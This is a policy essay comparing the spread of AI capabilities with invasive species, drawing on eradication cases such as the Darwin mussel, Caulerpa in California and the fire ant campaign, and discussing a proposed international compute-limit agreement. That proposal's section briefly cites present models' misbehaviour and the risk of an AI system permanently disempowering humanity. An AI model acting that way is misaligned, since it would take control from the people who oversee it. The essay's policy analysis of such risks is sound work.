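# Closing intervention windows for AI capabilities: what invasive species eradication can teach

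## What an intervention window is, and how AI is compared with an invasive species

An intervention window is the period in which a given action can still achieve its aim without imposing too great a burden. People who manage invasive species routinely deal with such windows. Invasive species are plants, animals and microbes that humans have carried outside their native range and that do harm there. A small crew can pull up a weed that grows in one valley, but once it has spread across a region, it may be impossible to remove at any price. It is much less clear whether the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in a similar way. The answer affects when a government or company should act on where an ability is heading, and when it should wait for evidence of harm.

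Acting early usually costs less than acting late, but there is less evidence to justify it. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can control a technology while it is young but cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In his example, engineers and lawmakers in 1908 could have changed the car's design and use without much trouble, but they had no means of foreseeing the air pollution.

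*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control, traces both halves of the dilemma to a common cause. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after people have built it into products, deployed it widely and arranged other things around it. The same process makes the technology difficult to reverse, so waiting for better evidence always makes reversal harder.

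Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised societies to prefer technologies that leave other options open and have a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and heavy fixed investment, such as nuclear power, because mistakes in them are slow and expensive to correct. Some later critics found his division into an early and a late phase too simple. Genus and Stirling report that these critics prefer to look at the middle, when developers and the people around them are still working out what a technology is for. Invasion biology describes the corresponding stages of an invasion in some detail.

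### The stages of an invasion and the invasion curve

An invasion starts with introduction, when people carry a species somewhere new and it escapes or is released. Establishment follows if the newcomers breed and sustain a population without further arrivals. The next stages are spread, when the population occupies more ground, and impact, when it harms native species, farms or people. Most species die in transport or fail to establish, and many of those that do establish cause no notable harm, as Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*. A manager who tried to remove every newcomer on sight would therefore spend most of the budget on species that would never have caused notable harm.

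Managers have a different action for each stage, beginning with prevention, which keeps a species out. *Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (Hester and Bland, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the actions that follow a species' arrival. Eradication means eliminating every individual and every seed from an area that new arrivals are unlikely to recolonise. Containment keeps the species inside a boundary, or at least slows its escape. Impact reduction holds its numbers below a level that people can accept, while mitigation leaves the species alone and protects whatever it threatens. Impact reduction and mitigation both accept that the species will stay, and "impact reduction" in a broad sense covers both. Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Containment in particular has no clear, universally accepted definition, according to *A review and refinement of the concept of containment*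 (2020).

North American managers went through most of this list with the emerald ash borer, a beetle that attacks ash trees. They began with eradication, then switched to containment when they saw how far the beetle had spread. When it turned up beyond the containment zone, they targeted the outlying populations, and they finally settled for impact reduction by biological control, the use of one species to suppress another. Hester and Bland observe that many programmes move from eradication to lesser aims in this way by default, rather than choosing them at the start.

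The invasion curve in the Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), an Australian state policy, plots the area a species occupies against time. The S-shaped line is flat while the species is absent or rare, steep as it spreads, and flat again once it has filled its potential range. Four actions are marked along the line from left to right, each with a rough return on money spent: 1:100 for prevention, 1:25 for eradication, 1:5–10 for containment and 1:1–5 for "asset-based protection", another name for mitigation. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of the world's biodiversity, similarly explains in its glossary that the curve shows eradication becoming less probable and more costly as a species spreads.

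The curve is a schematic and was not plotted from data. The *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030* labelled the Victorian ratios "indicative only" when it reprinted them. The 2010 framework itself contains a large exception. Biological control of weeds in Australia has returned about $23 for every dollar since 1903, close to the figure for eradication, although managers often turn to it when a weed is already widespread. Fleming, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Invasive species and their impacts on agri-ecosystems*, call the curve a "conceptual function" and list assumptions that may fail. One is that damage rises in a straight line with pest density, which is unlikely for predators such as wild dogs and unknown for many other species. Another is that protecting assets indefinitely costs less than greatly reducing the whole population. They also think the curve suits species with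 well-defined ranges and slow-moving fronts, and may not suit those that roam widely or whose seeds travel on the wind. This last caveat matters for AI because copies can be sent across the world within hours.

The curve is also limited because its vertical axis measures area rather than harm. Haubrock and colleagues treat spread and impact as separate dimensions, which gives four possible states for an established population. Managers often fail to act in time when a population has visibly spread but has had little visible impact. The harm may be delayed, indirect or unmeasured. Acting on a trajectory means acting when a population is in this state, or earlier, when it has neither spread nor done visible damage.

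### What spreads when an AI capability spreads

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve the outputs. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which means computing an output from an input, takes far less computing power for each use. "Compute" means the computing power used for either purpose, and researchers often measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

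The weights are an ordinary computer file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, so they can still alter it, refuse a customer or shut it down. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model, and they can't control the copies after that.

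A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. It can spread to new people in two ways. Somebody can obtain a copy of weights that already have it, or learn enough about the method to train a new model that has it. Both routes require chips, which is why people who want to control the technology focus so much on them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that treats advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Proponents of the analogy acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

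### How far the comparison holds

A few writers have compared AI with invasive species. Sean McDonald's "AI is an Invasive Species" (2024) and Martin Börjesson's "AI as an Invasive Species" (2025) are both short pieces. Stone and Stone (2025) make the comparison at greater length in *Python Hunting*. One is a law professor in Florida, and the other is a practising lawyer and general counsel to an AI security company. They compare the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Everglades with robots, driverless taxis and drones that keep running after their owners abandon them. They want the law to require licences for high-risk machines and a bounty fund financed before anything goes wrong. They consider the objections that it is too soon to regulate and that it is already too late, and they worry more about being too late.

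Their subject is physical machines, though, and a taxi doesn't multiply after it is abandoned. Model weights are more like an organism that multiplies, because copying them takes very little time or computing power. The table compares AI with an invasive species on that basis. The comparison is an inference from the definitions above, and neither invasion biologists nor AI researchers have established it.

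| In an invasion | In AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Capability | Loose |
| Propagule (a seed, a pregnant female, anything that can start a population) | Copy of the weights, or the know-how to train a new model | Close for weights, loose for know-how |
| Habitat | Available chips, with the electricity and skill to use them | Fairly close |
| Containment | Weights on guarded servers; limits on who can buy chips | Fairly close |
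| Eradication | Withdrawing a capability, or preventing anyone from building it | Loose |
| Impact | Harm from use of the capability | Loose |

The first row is the weakest. A laboratory can train a model with the same capability as a rival's without ever seeing the rival's weights, whereas Florida's Burmese pythons could only have come from other pythons. This difference also weakens the eradication row. Eradication by definition requires an area that new arrivals are unlikely to recolonise, and that condition is hard to meet while the know-how is in circulation and chips are for sale, even if every existing copy were gone. The eradication row also combines withdrawal after release with prevention before it, which are separate stages on the invasion curve with very different costs. The impact comparison is limited too, because a python does damage simply by eating, while the harm from a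 capability depends a good deal on who uses it and for what. The habitat row holds up better, although chipmakers enlarge this habitat every year.

Because many rows match only loosely, it is fair to ask how the comparison is useful. Hatz addressed the same question about nuclear weapons after reviewing 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of that analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and hard to detect, so the lessons do not transfer. Hatz answers that most of the works do not need the two domains to be alike. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a strategic situation precisely, collect warnings about what failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss by pointing out that serious people once proposed something equally bold. Mismatches can also be useful. Scholars who asked whether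 AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency learned a good deal from working out why a straight copy would fail.

None of this is proof. History has no control group, and the nuclear case is a single case, as several of the scholars in the review concede. Invasion biology has many more cases, since Hester and Bland cite some 1,200 eradications of mammals on islands alone. A pattern across that many cases is decent evidence about mammals on islands, but it isn't direct evidence about model weights. The curve can suggest responses other than "ban" or "allow", as well as hypotheses, for instance that the cost of withdrawing a capability climbs steeply with the number of independent holders. Those hypotheses have to be tested with evidence from AI itself.

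### Technical and political windows

A technical window is open while an action can still work, and a political window is open while someone with the power to take that action is willing to. Hester and Bland make a similar distinction when they assess responses to a new pest. Technical feasibility depends on the species' biology, how easy it is to find and how well the available tools work. Socio-political feasibility includes public attitudes, land ownership and the prospect of long-term funding. They also consider economic feasibility, which compares costs with benefits. Here it counts as part of the technical window, because a window is open only while the cost is bearable.

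Either window can be open while the other is shut. Animal welfare advocates have fought culls of invasive mammals that managers considered necessary, and Haubrock and colleagues list the gap between what is politically permissible and what is ecologically optimal among the main reasons management disappoints. Political will can also outlast the practical means of eradication. The Victorian Government admitted that eradication had often served as an "aspirational goal" where success was highly unlikely.

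Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the two windows for a new technology will tend not to be open at the same time, because the visible harm that makes people willing to act comes late. The early nuclear age is a partial exception. Between 1944 and 1951, according to the historical work that Hatz reviews, the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, nations would have surrendered the technology to an international body with control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The technical window was also still open, because the United States held the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The plan still failed. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance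 permanent, and Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic politics weakened support in the United States.

Having both kinds of window open was therefore not enough, at least in this case, because the rival states also had to find the terms fair. The superpowers agreed two decades later, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, once each could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from more countries. The treaty left the existing arsenals in place, so in invasive species terms it aimed for containment, a much smaller goal than the one proposed in 1946.

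## The case for acting before harm appears

Some people who accept Collingridge's dilemma conclude that governments should act while action can still work, even if the evidence is thin. For an invasive species, their argument runs as follows:

1. The harm an invader does grows with the area it occupies, and people tend to notice the harm well after the spread.
2. As that area grows, the chance of removing the invader falls and the cost rises.
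3. A response takes time to organise, and the invader keeps spreading meanwhile.
4. Many invaders do obvious harm only after they have become too widespread to remove.
5. A rule that permits removal only after obvious harm will therefore tend to permit it only once it will fail.

The conclusion depends mostly on premise 4, which the first three make plausible but don't prove. To see when waiting is safe, let V be the area at which people first notice the harm, and R the largest area that crews can clear. If the invader doubles its area every T years and a response takes d years to organise, the invader will cover V × 2^(d/T) by the time work starts. Waiting for harm is safe only if that area is below R. Suppose a weed becomes a nuisance at 10 hectares and doubles its area every year, and a response takes three years to organise. The weed will cover 80 hectares when the crews arrive. If they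 can clear at most 50 hectares, they can no longer eradicate it, although they could have done so when it first became a nuisance.

Premise 4 is false for some invaders. Between 1971 and 1980, four species of seabird stopped breeding on Langara Island, off British Columbia, probably because of Norway rats. Crews put out 3,905 bait stations in July 1995, most of the rats were gone by August, and nobody caught one in the next three years. Many seabirds were lost during the long wait, but the rats could still be removed because they had nowhere to spread beyond the island's 3,100 hectares. The argument also requires some reason to expect harm from a particular species, since most introduced species never cause much.

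### Crude action and careful study

The ecologist Daniel Simberloff argued in *How Much Information on Population Biology Is Needed to Manage Introduced Species?* (2003) that managers can often act against a new invasion without knowing much about how fast the species breeds, how far it disperses or what limits its numbers. Fast, crude methods such as digging, trapping and poisoning may remove a small population before anyone has worked out its growth rate. The population spreads while research is under way, and a call for more research can become an excuse for doing nothing. Simberloff thought detailed study was more useful once a species was well established and managers needed to refine long-term control.

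A study is worth waiting for only if its result could change what managers do and will arrive while they can still act on it. Learning that a weed spreads 20% faster than expected, for example, rarely changes the decision to dig it up.

Some knowledge is still essential. Managers have to identify the species, know of at least one method that kills it, and have the legal power to use that method wherever the species lives. They also need to know whether it will come back. British Columbia's campaign to eradicate the codling moth, an apple pest, relied on releasing sterilised males to mate with wild females, which would then produce no young. But the males released in spring flew weakly and competed badly for mates, and in 1998, after several years of releases, managers dropped eradication as their immediate goal. The moth was a long-established pest, so this failure fits Simberloff's distinction,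 but it also shows that even crude methods have to work on the target species.

### The black-striped mussel in Darwin

On 27 March 1999, divers surveying the port of Darwin, in northern Australia, found a small mussel growing on the hulls, ropes and pontoons of Cullen Bay Marina. Willan, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Outbreak of Mytilopsis sallei*, put its density at 23,650 per square metre. Divers had found none in the previous dry season, so Willan and colleagues concluded that the outbreak had begun less than six months earlier.

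The black-striped mussel comes from the tropical western Atlantic. It matures at four weeks and can produce 50,000 offspring, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications*. It was on no Australian pest list, and little published information was available. Ferguson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Australia's Response to the Black Striped Mussel Incursion*, explains why the government still acted quickly. The mussel threatened pearl farms and fisheries, and it was a close relative of the zebra mussel, which had fouled pipes and boats across North America at enormous expense. Removal also seemed possible because Darwin's marinas have lock gates between them and the sea, which they need because the tides rise and fall by up to eight metres.

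A museum curator identified the mussel on 29 March. By 1 April the territory's cabinet had amended the fisheries law to cover aquatic pests, approved spending without a fixed limit and quarantined three marinas. Cullen Bay, the largest, covers 12.5 hectares and holds about 600 million litres of water. Searchers had found a sparse population in the second marina and a lightly fouled boat in the third, and traced both to Cullen Bay.

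Boats were the harder problem. Ferguson counts 223 in the three marinas and 197 more that had left since October, including 57 from the prawn fleet. Officials built a database to trace the boats, and divers inspected about 250 vessels and structures while armed spotters watched for crocodiles. Crews hauled some boats out of the water and burned a bamboo raft that had sailed from Indonesia and picked up mussels while on display in the marina.

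Scientists worked out the treatment as they went along. They started with chlorine because people had used it against zebra mussels, but many of the Darwin mussels survived. Copper sulphate then killed every mussel in a trial at the second marina, so crews added it to all three. By Willan and colleagues' figures they used about 187 tonnes of chlorine compounds and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate. (Ferguson's figure of 6,000 tonnes of copper sulphate must be a slip, as it implies over a thousand times more copper in the water than chemists measured.)

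The campaign nearly ended too early. Officials let the first cleaned boats leave on 12 April, but four days later inspectors found live mussels on departing vessels, and the marina closed again. Sorters opened shells and found two live mussels and two freshly dead ones among hundreds of thousands of dead. Crews dosed those spots again, and the marinas reopened on 23 April, 27 days after the discovery.

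The eradication cost the Northern Territory more than A$2.2 million and involved over 300 people. It also killed a lot of other marine life, including four tonnes of fish in Cullen Bay. Ferguson weighs this against a national pearling industry worth A$350 million a year and a prawn fishery worth more than A$110 million, though nobody could say how much of either the mussel would have damaged. The government acted on where it expected the invasion to lead, judging mainly from a related species' record on another continent.

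### *Caulerpa taxifolia* in the Mediterranean and California

*Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical green alga popular with aquarium keepers, allows a closer comparison because the same strain reached two coasts where people responded very differently. In 1984, some of the alga escaped into the sea from the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco, where it was on display. *Introduction of the tropical alga Caulerpa taxifolia and its invasion* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991) reports that it took hold just below the museum, survived winter water of 11 to 13°C and grew on rock, sand and mud at depths of 3 to 35 metres. By the summer of 1990 it had reached Cap Martin, three kilometres to the east.

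Calls to eradicate the alga came in 1991, when removal might still have been possible, but nobody carried it out. By the end of 2000 the alga had colonised about 131 square kilometres of seabed off six countries, in 103 separate areas along 191 kilometres of coast.

The Californian response began on 12 June 2000, when divers mapping eelgrass for a power company noticed an unfamiliar plant in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, a 150-hectare estuary north of San Diego. Anderson (2005), in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*, gives the infested area as about 1,000 square metres. Treatment started 17 days after the discovery. A few weeks later the alga turned up in two small basins at Huntington Harbour, near Los Angeles, and crews treated those too.

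The response was fast partly because of luck and improvisation. The divers were already working in the lagoon, so they could start at once. There was no contingency fund, so an official at the regional water board classed the alga as the equivalent of an oil spill, which released US$100,000 of emergency money and shortened the permit process. Tests in small containers ruled out most herbicides, and dredging clouded the water too much, so the divers covered each colony with black plastic sheeting, sealed the edges with bags of gravel and put chlorine underneath.

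Several scientists objected, some because they wanted to study how the alga would grow in California before anyone killed it, and others because they thought eradication was impossible, since nobody in the United States had ever eradicated a marine alga. Anderson, who took part in the campaign and so is not a neutral source, reports that a scientific panel was still divided in January 2002. Six of its eleven members put the chance of success below 50%, and the other five put it at around 80%.

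Divers found the last plants in September 2002 at the lagoon and in November 2002 at the harbour. To check how many plants they might have missed, the team hid plastic fronds on the seabed and counted how many the searchers found. A single pass found between 30% and 80% of them, depending mainly on how clear the water was, so one survey that found no plants was weak evidence that none remained. The agencies kept searching for years before declaring success in a joint news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication*, on 12 July 2006. The total cost was US$7.6 million, according to the *Species Regional Summary* in NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species.

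The Mediterranean infestation in 2000 covered about 130,000 times the area that California's divers faced at Agua Hedionda. That difference in scale is the best evidence in either case for acting early, but California also had a large advantage over Monaco because it could learn from the Mediterranean. The United States had listed the alga as a noxious weed in 1999 because of what had happened there, and Anderson thinks this awareness saved weeks or months. Darwin's officials could likewise point to the zebra mussel. Both governments acted before they saw harm at home, but only after it had been seen elsewhere.

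### Halting AI training before a dangerous model exists

People who want to act early on AI have less evidence to cite, because the system they fear most does not yet exist in any country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, still propose acting early in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that building it with current methods would risk human extinction, and that the only acceptable course is to prevent it until researchers have solved the main safety problems, which could take decades.

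Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly four and five times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train larger successors.

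Inspectors would enforce this by monitoring AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading AI chip in 2025, when 16 of them cost about US$500,000. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea".

Their argument against waiting to pause closely follows the one about invasive species. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, so a plan to stop just short of one could easily overshoot. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive measures. Chips also keep spreading, and states may build secret facilities as they come to see the military value of AI. Large data centres play the same role as the marina with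 a lock gate in the Darwin case, and the plan works only while dangerous training cannot happen outside them.

Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would drop out of the monitored range. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, and why they say only that the agreement would probably work "if implemented today". They wrote that in 2025, and by their own estimate the same limit would already allow considerably more capable models.

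The claim that control gets harder with time has good support, at least for control through chips, but the claim about harm is much less secure. Damage from mussels would have mounted as they spread, so people would have had several warnings. Scher and colleagues fear a system that could permanently disempower humanity, and the first unmistakable harm from such a system might come too late for anyone to respond. If they are right, waiting for harm is a worse policy for AI than for mussels. But their argument lacks the kind of track record that persuaded Darwin and California. It relies instead on the misbehaviour of present models, the difficulty of understanding how they work and the opinions of experts. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a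 reason to take the danger seriously.

They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also accept that the political will is missing. They suggest that governments start with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement, although by their own reasoning the technical position worsens in the meantime.

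An AI company could apply the same reasoning on a far smaller scale, in its own safety policy. Suppose the policy calls for extra precautions once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the company counts only a speed-up it has already measured, the precautions will start after the speed-up does. The precautions can start earlier if the company also counts a speed-up it expects from models it has not yet built.

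The choice affects Scher and colleagues' proposal. They want a halt in place before AI can speed up research into algorithms, because such systems could compensate for limits on hardware. Officials in Darwin could show sceptics a rope covered in mussels, but outsiders could not easily check a company's forecast about models that do not exist yet.

### Famous successes and hindsight

The Darwin and California campaigns appear in accounts of rapid response because they succeeded. The Northern Territory Government describes its campaign as the world's first eradication of an established marine pest, and the Californian agencies called theirs one of only a few eradications of an invasive marine alga. Anyone who reasons from these two cases alone will probably overrate early action, because failed campaigns get less attention and unnecessary ones may be mistaken for successes.

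Needless eradication campaigns are hard to recognise afterwards. When spongy moths, a forest pest formerly called gypsy moths, turn up in western North America, they fail to establish at about two-thirds of the sites even without intervention. If officials spray a site and the moths disappear, people credit the spraying, even though the moths would probably have disappeared anyway.

Similar doubts apply to both marine cases. In *Environmental Emergency*, Wells (2019) asks why the Darwin mussel never established itself outside the marinas, and notes that it naturally lives in fresh or brackish water. His explanation, as summarised in NIMPIS's *Mytilopsis sallei*, an entry in Australia's marine pest database, is that larvae swept through the lock into much saltier water may have died of the shock. Inspectors have since found the mussel on several vessels arriving in Darwin, but no population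 is known to have established anywhere in Australia. The inspections may have prevented it, or the harbour may never have suited the mussel. In the California case, extensive spread along the open coast is unlikely, according to NEMESIS.

These doubts reduce the benefit we can credit to early action, but they don't eliminate it. The mussel had already reached a second marina, and nearly 200 boats that might have carried it had left for other places, some of which may also have had sheltered, brackish water. A low risk on California's open coast is also weak evidence of a low risk in the state's other lagoons.

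Two cases chosen for their success cannot show how often early action works or whether it is worthwhile on average, because that requires counting failures and false alarms too. They can show that success is possible. People removed an established marine pest with household-type chemicals, plastic sheeting and partial knowledge, which some specialists had thought impossible. The cases also record what people believed at the time. In January 2002, when divers were within a year of finding the last plant, a majority of California's panel still expected the campaign to fail. The panel's estimates, which hindsight could not have influenced, show that experts can be too pessimistic about removing a small population, although one panel is not evidence that they usually are.

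## The case for waiting until harm is shown

Others draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge's dilemma. Since most introduced species do little harm, people who act early will often pick the wrong target and may do damage themselves. Waiting keeps the decision open until better evidence arrives. Most people who hold this view would still monitor for harm, but would save costly or restrictive measures until someone has measured it.

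### Judging species by their effects

The best-known ecological version of this view is *Don't judge species on their origins* (Davis, Chew and colleagues, 2011), a comment in *Nature* by 19 ecologists. They argued that conservationists had come to treat foreign origin as evidence of harm. They wanted managers to set priorities by whether a species helps or damages biodiversity, human health and the economy. They accepted that some introductions had been disastrous, such as the avian malaria that killed off more than half of Hawaii's native bird species, and they didn't want governments to stop keeping dangerous species out.

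Davis and colleagues objected to campaigns that rested on assumed harm. Tamarisks are shrubs from Eurasia and Africa that Americans planted for ornament and shade. When water ran short in parts of the south-west in the 1930s, people blamed the shrubs, and from 1942 they attacked them with herbicides, bulldozers and a machine called the LeTourneau Tree Crusher. Ecologists later found that tamarisks use water at about the same rate as comparable native plants. An endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, now prefers to nest in them. Congress still authorised US$80 million for tamarisk control between 2005 and 2009. In northern Australia, park staff and hundreds of volunteers spent 20 years digging a Mexican plant called devil's claw out of 60 kilometres of creek bed. The plant is still there, and Davis and colleagues found little evidence that it had ever warranted the effort.

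Daniel Simberloff, who had argued for quick and crude removal of new invaders, wrote the reply, *Non-natives: 141 scientists object* (Simberloff, 2011), on behalf of its signatories. He answered that no one was campaigning against all introduced species ("Nobody tries to eradicate wheat"). His more serious objection was that severe harm may take decades to appear, as it did with the Brazilian pepper shrub in Florida. Some species also change a whole ecosystem through effects on the soil that are hard to see at first. Managers who declare a new arrival harmless may therefore make bad decisions about it.

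Davis and colleagues had already conceded that a harmless non-native species might become harmful later, but they added that the same is true of natives. That is true, but managers who wait for a new arrival to cause trouble might lose an early chance to remove it. Waiting loses no such chance with a native species, because it has usually been widespread all along.

The two groups also cited different records from the Galápagos Islands. Davis and colleagues counted 4 successes in 30 planned plant eradications since 1996, while Simberloff counted 27 invasive species eradicated there. Both figures can be right, because Davis's count covers only plants and Simberloff's appears to cover every kind of organism.

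The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. *Why I was not one of the 141 scientists who objected* (2011), a scientist's blog post, defended Davis and colleagues by arguing that they had attacked the division of species into native and alien, not concern about particular invaders. Simberloff also wanted managers to rank species by impact. The remaining dispute was over whether a predicted impact should count. In a letter printed alongside Simberloff's, Lerdau and Wickham complained that Davis and colleagues had set an unrealistically high standard, since studies of impact can take years and control is often cheaper soon after detection. They proposed ranking new species by traits that biologists can look up quickly, such as how fast a species breeds, how far it disperses, and whether its usual food has close relatives in the new range. Anyone who wants to wait until harm is shown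 has to explain why such a forecast is not good enough.

### The campaign against the red imported fire ant

People who distrust large interventions can most easily cite the American campaign against fire ants. Two South American species entered through the port of Mobile, Alabama, one around 1918 and the other, the red imported fire ant, in the 1930s. They sting, and their mounds get in the way of farm machinery. Allen (1958), in *History of the Imported Fire Ant in the Southeast*, relays an estimate that the ants occupied 200,000 to 300,000 acres by 1932, two or three million by 1950 and 20 to 30 million by 1958. People probably caused much of the later spread by moving colonies in soil and nursery plants.

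In 1957 Congress voted US$2.4 million for a joint federal and state programme. The Department of Agriculture planned to treat all infested land, whoever owned it, with two pounds per acre of heptachlor or dieldrin, both long-lasting insecticides. One treatment was supposed to kill the ants and keep others out for at least three years, while crews treated the surrounding land.

DeWitt and George (1960), in *Pesticide-Wildlife Review*, collected field studies of wildlife after the treatment. On treated land in Montgomery County, Alabama, the number of breeding pairs of birds fell from 457 to about 220. Species that lived on or near the ground disappeared, while those in the treetops were unaffected. On another Alabama site, the number of wild turkeys fell from 80 to 12 in the first winter after treatment, although turkey numbers on untreated land nearby were normal.

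In 1962 the programme switched to mirex, which seemed far better suited. Crews scattered corncob grit soaked in soybean oil and a little mirex, and worker ants carried it home and shared it with the queen and her brood before any of them fell ill. Such a bait needs a poison that acts slowly whether an ant eats a little or a lot. Williams, in *The Development of Toxic Baits* (1983), reports that of 5,730 chemicals tested by the end of 1981, only mirex acted slowly across a hundredfold range of doses. One application used 4.2 grams of mirex per hectare, about a five-hundredth of the earlier dose of heptachlor.

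Between 1962 and 1978, crews treated 140 million acres with the bait. *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* (Drees and Gold, 2003) puts the area at about 46.6 million acres if land treated more than once is counted only once. The ants kept spreading, and John Quarles, deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Congress that the infested area had grown from 26 million acres in 1959 to more than 126 million (House Committee on Agriculture, *Fire Ant Eradication Program*, 1975). These figures don't show how far the ants would have spread without the bait, but the programme had not eradicated them.

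Official reviewers had noticed much earlier. In 1965 the Comptroller General, the federal government's chief auditor, found that the infested area had grown by 11 million acres while the programme spent US$24.7 million, which he blamed on a lack of systematic execution. Two years later the National Academy of Sciences concluded that eradication was not feasible, and would be inadvisable even if it were. The department still planned a bigger campaign. Time's *Fighting the Fire Ant* describes a plan to drop 450 million pounds of bait on 150 million acres in nine states, which three conservation groups sued to stop.

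By then the case against mirex was growing. Eisler (1985), in *Mirex Hazards to Fish, Wildlife, and Invertebrates*, reviews evidence that mirex hardly breaks down, accumulates in fat and becomes more concentrated up the food chain. It caused liver tumours in mice and rats and killed crayfish days after exposure to minute amounts, and chemists found it in human fat and milk. The bait also killed other ants attracted to oil. In studies that Eisler cites, populations of those ants were still low or absent 14 months after treatment, whereas fire ants were more numerous than before it. The treatment may have helped the fire ants by removing their competitors.

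The department announced that it would end the joint programme in June 1975, saying EPA restrictions had forced it to live with the ants. Quarles replied that the department had given up on eradication before the EPA issued its first restriction. Allen, a fierce critic of the campaign who worked for Alabama's game agency, thought it had become "a control program, pure and simple" by October 1958. According to *Mirex: a risk benefit evaluation*, the EPA and the state of Mississippi agreed to phase out mirex, with the last permitted use ending in June 1978. Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* puts the cost of the mirex campaign at close to US$200 million and reports that the ant specialist E. O. Wilson called it the "Vietnam of entomology".

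This is good evidence that a large intervention can do serious damage and still fail. It is much weaker evidence against acting early, because the ants had already infested more than 20 million acres when the federal campaign began. The earliest organised effort that Drees and Gold list, in 1937, covered 2,000 acres, and Allen reports that officials soon abandoned it.

The people who asked for proof of harm in 1958 were right to distrust the remedy, but the evidence of harm was also thin, and it led them to badly underestimate the fire ant. Allen pointed out that only two states had listed it among their twenty most important insects, and he agreed with an Alabama entomologist that it was a nuisance and not an economic pest. Yet Drees and Gold cite an estimate of US$1.2 billion a year for damage and control in Texas alone. One reason for the underestimate may be that nobody yet knew about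 colonies with several queens, which researchers reported in the early 1970s. These colonies can produce three to ten times as many mounds on the same ground.

After the failure, entomologists settled for reducing the impact of fire ants. From the mid-1980s they advised people to treat places where the ants caused trouble, such as lawns, playgrounds and electrical equipment, and to tolerate them elsewhere. They also advised against scattering bait where fire ants were few and native ants might compete with them.

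### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, also prefer to deal with harm where it occurs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to thinking of it as a separate species, by which they mean an autonomous being with superhuman intelligence. The comparison with invasive species is about how a capability spreads, so their objection only partly applies to it.

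Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest of the three. Factories took around 40 years to replace steam with electric power, because owners gained little until they had rebuilt the factory around the new motors. In dangerous settings, people have further reasons to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

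"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most harm comes when people put AI to use, so slow adoption gives regulators and users time to notice trouble. Some of its figures are out of date. It cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Models have improved a great deal since then. The argument concerns the gap between what models can do and what organisations let them do, so better models don't refute it, but the gap needs to be measured again.

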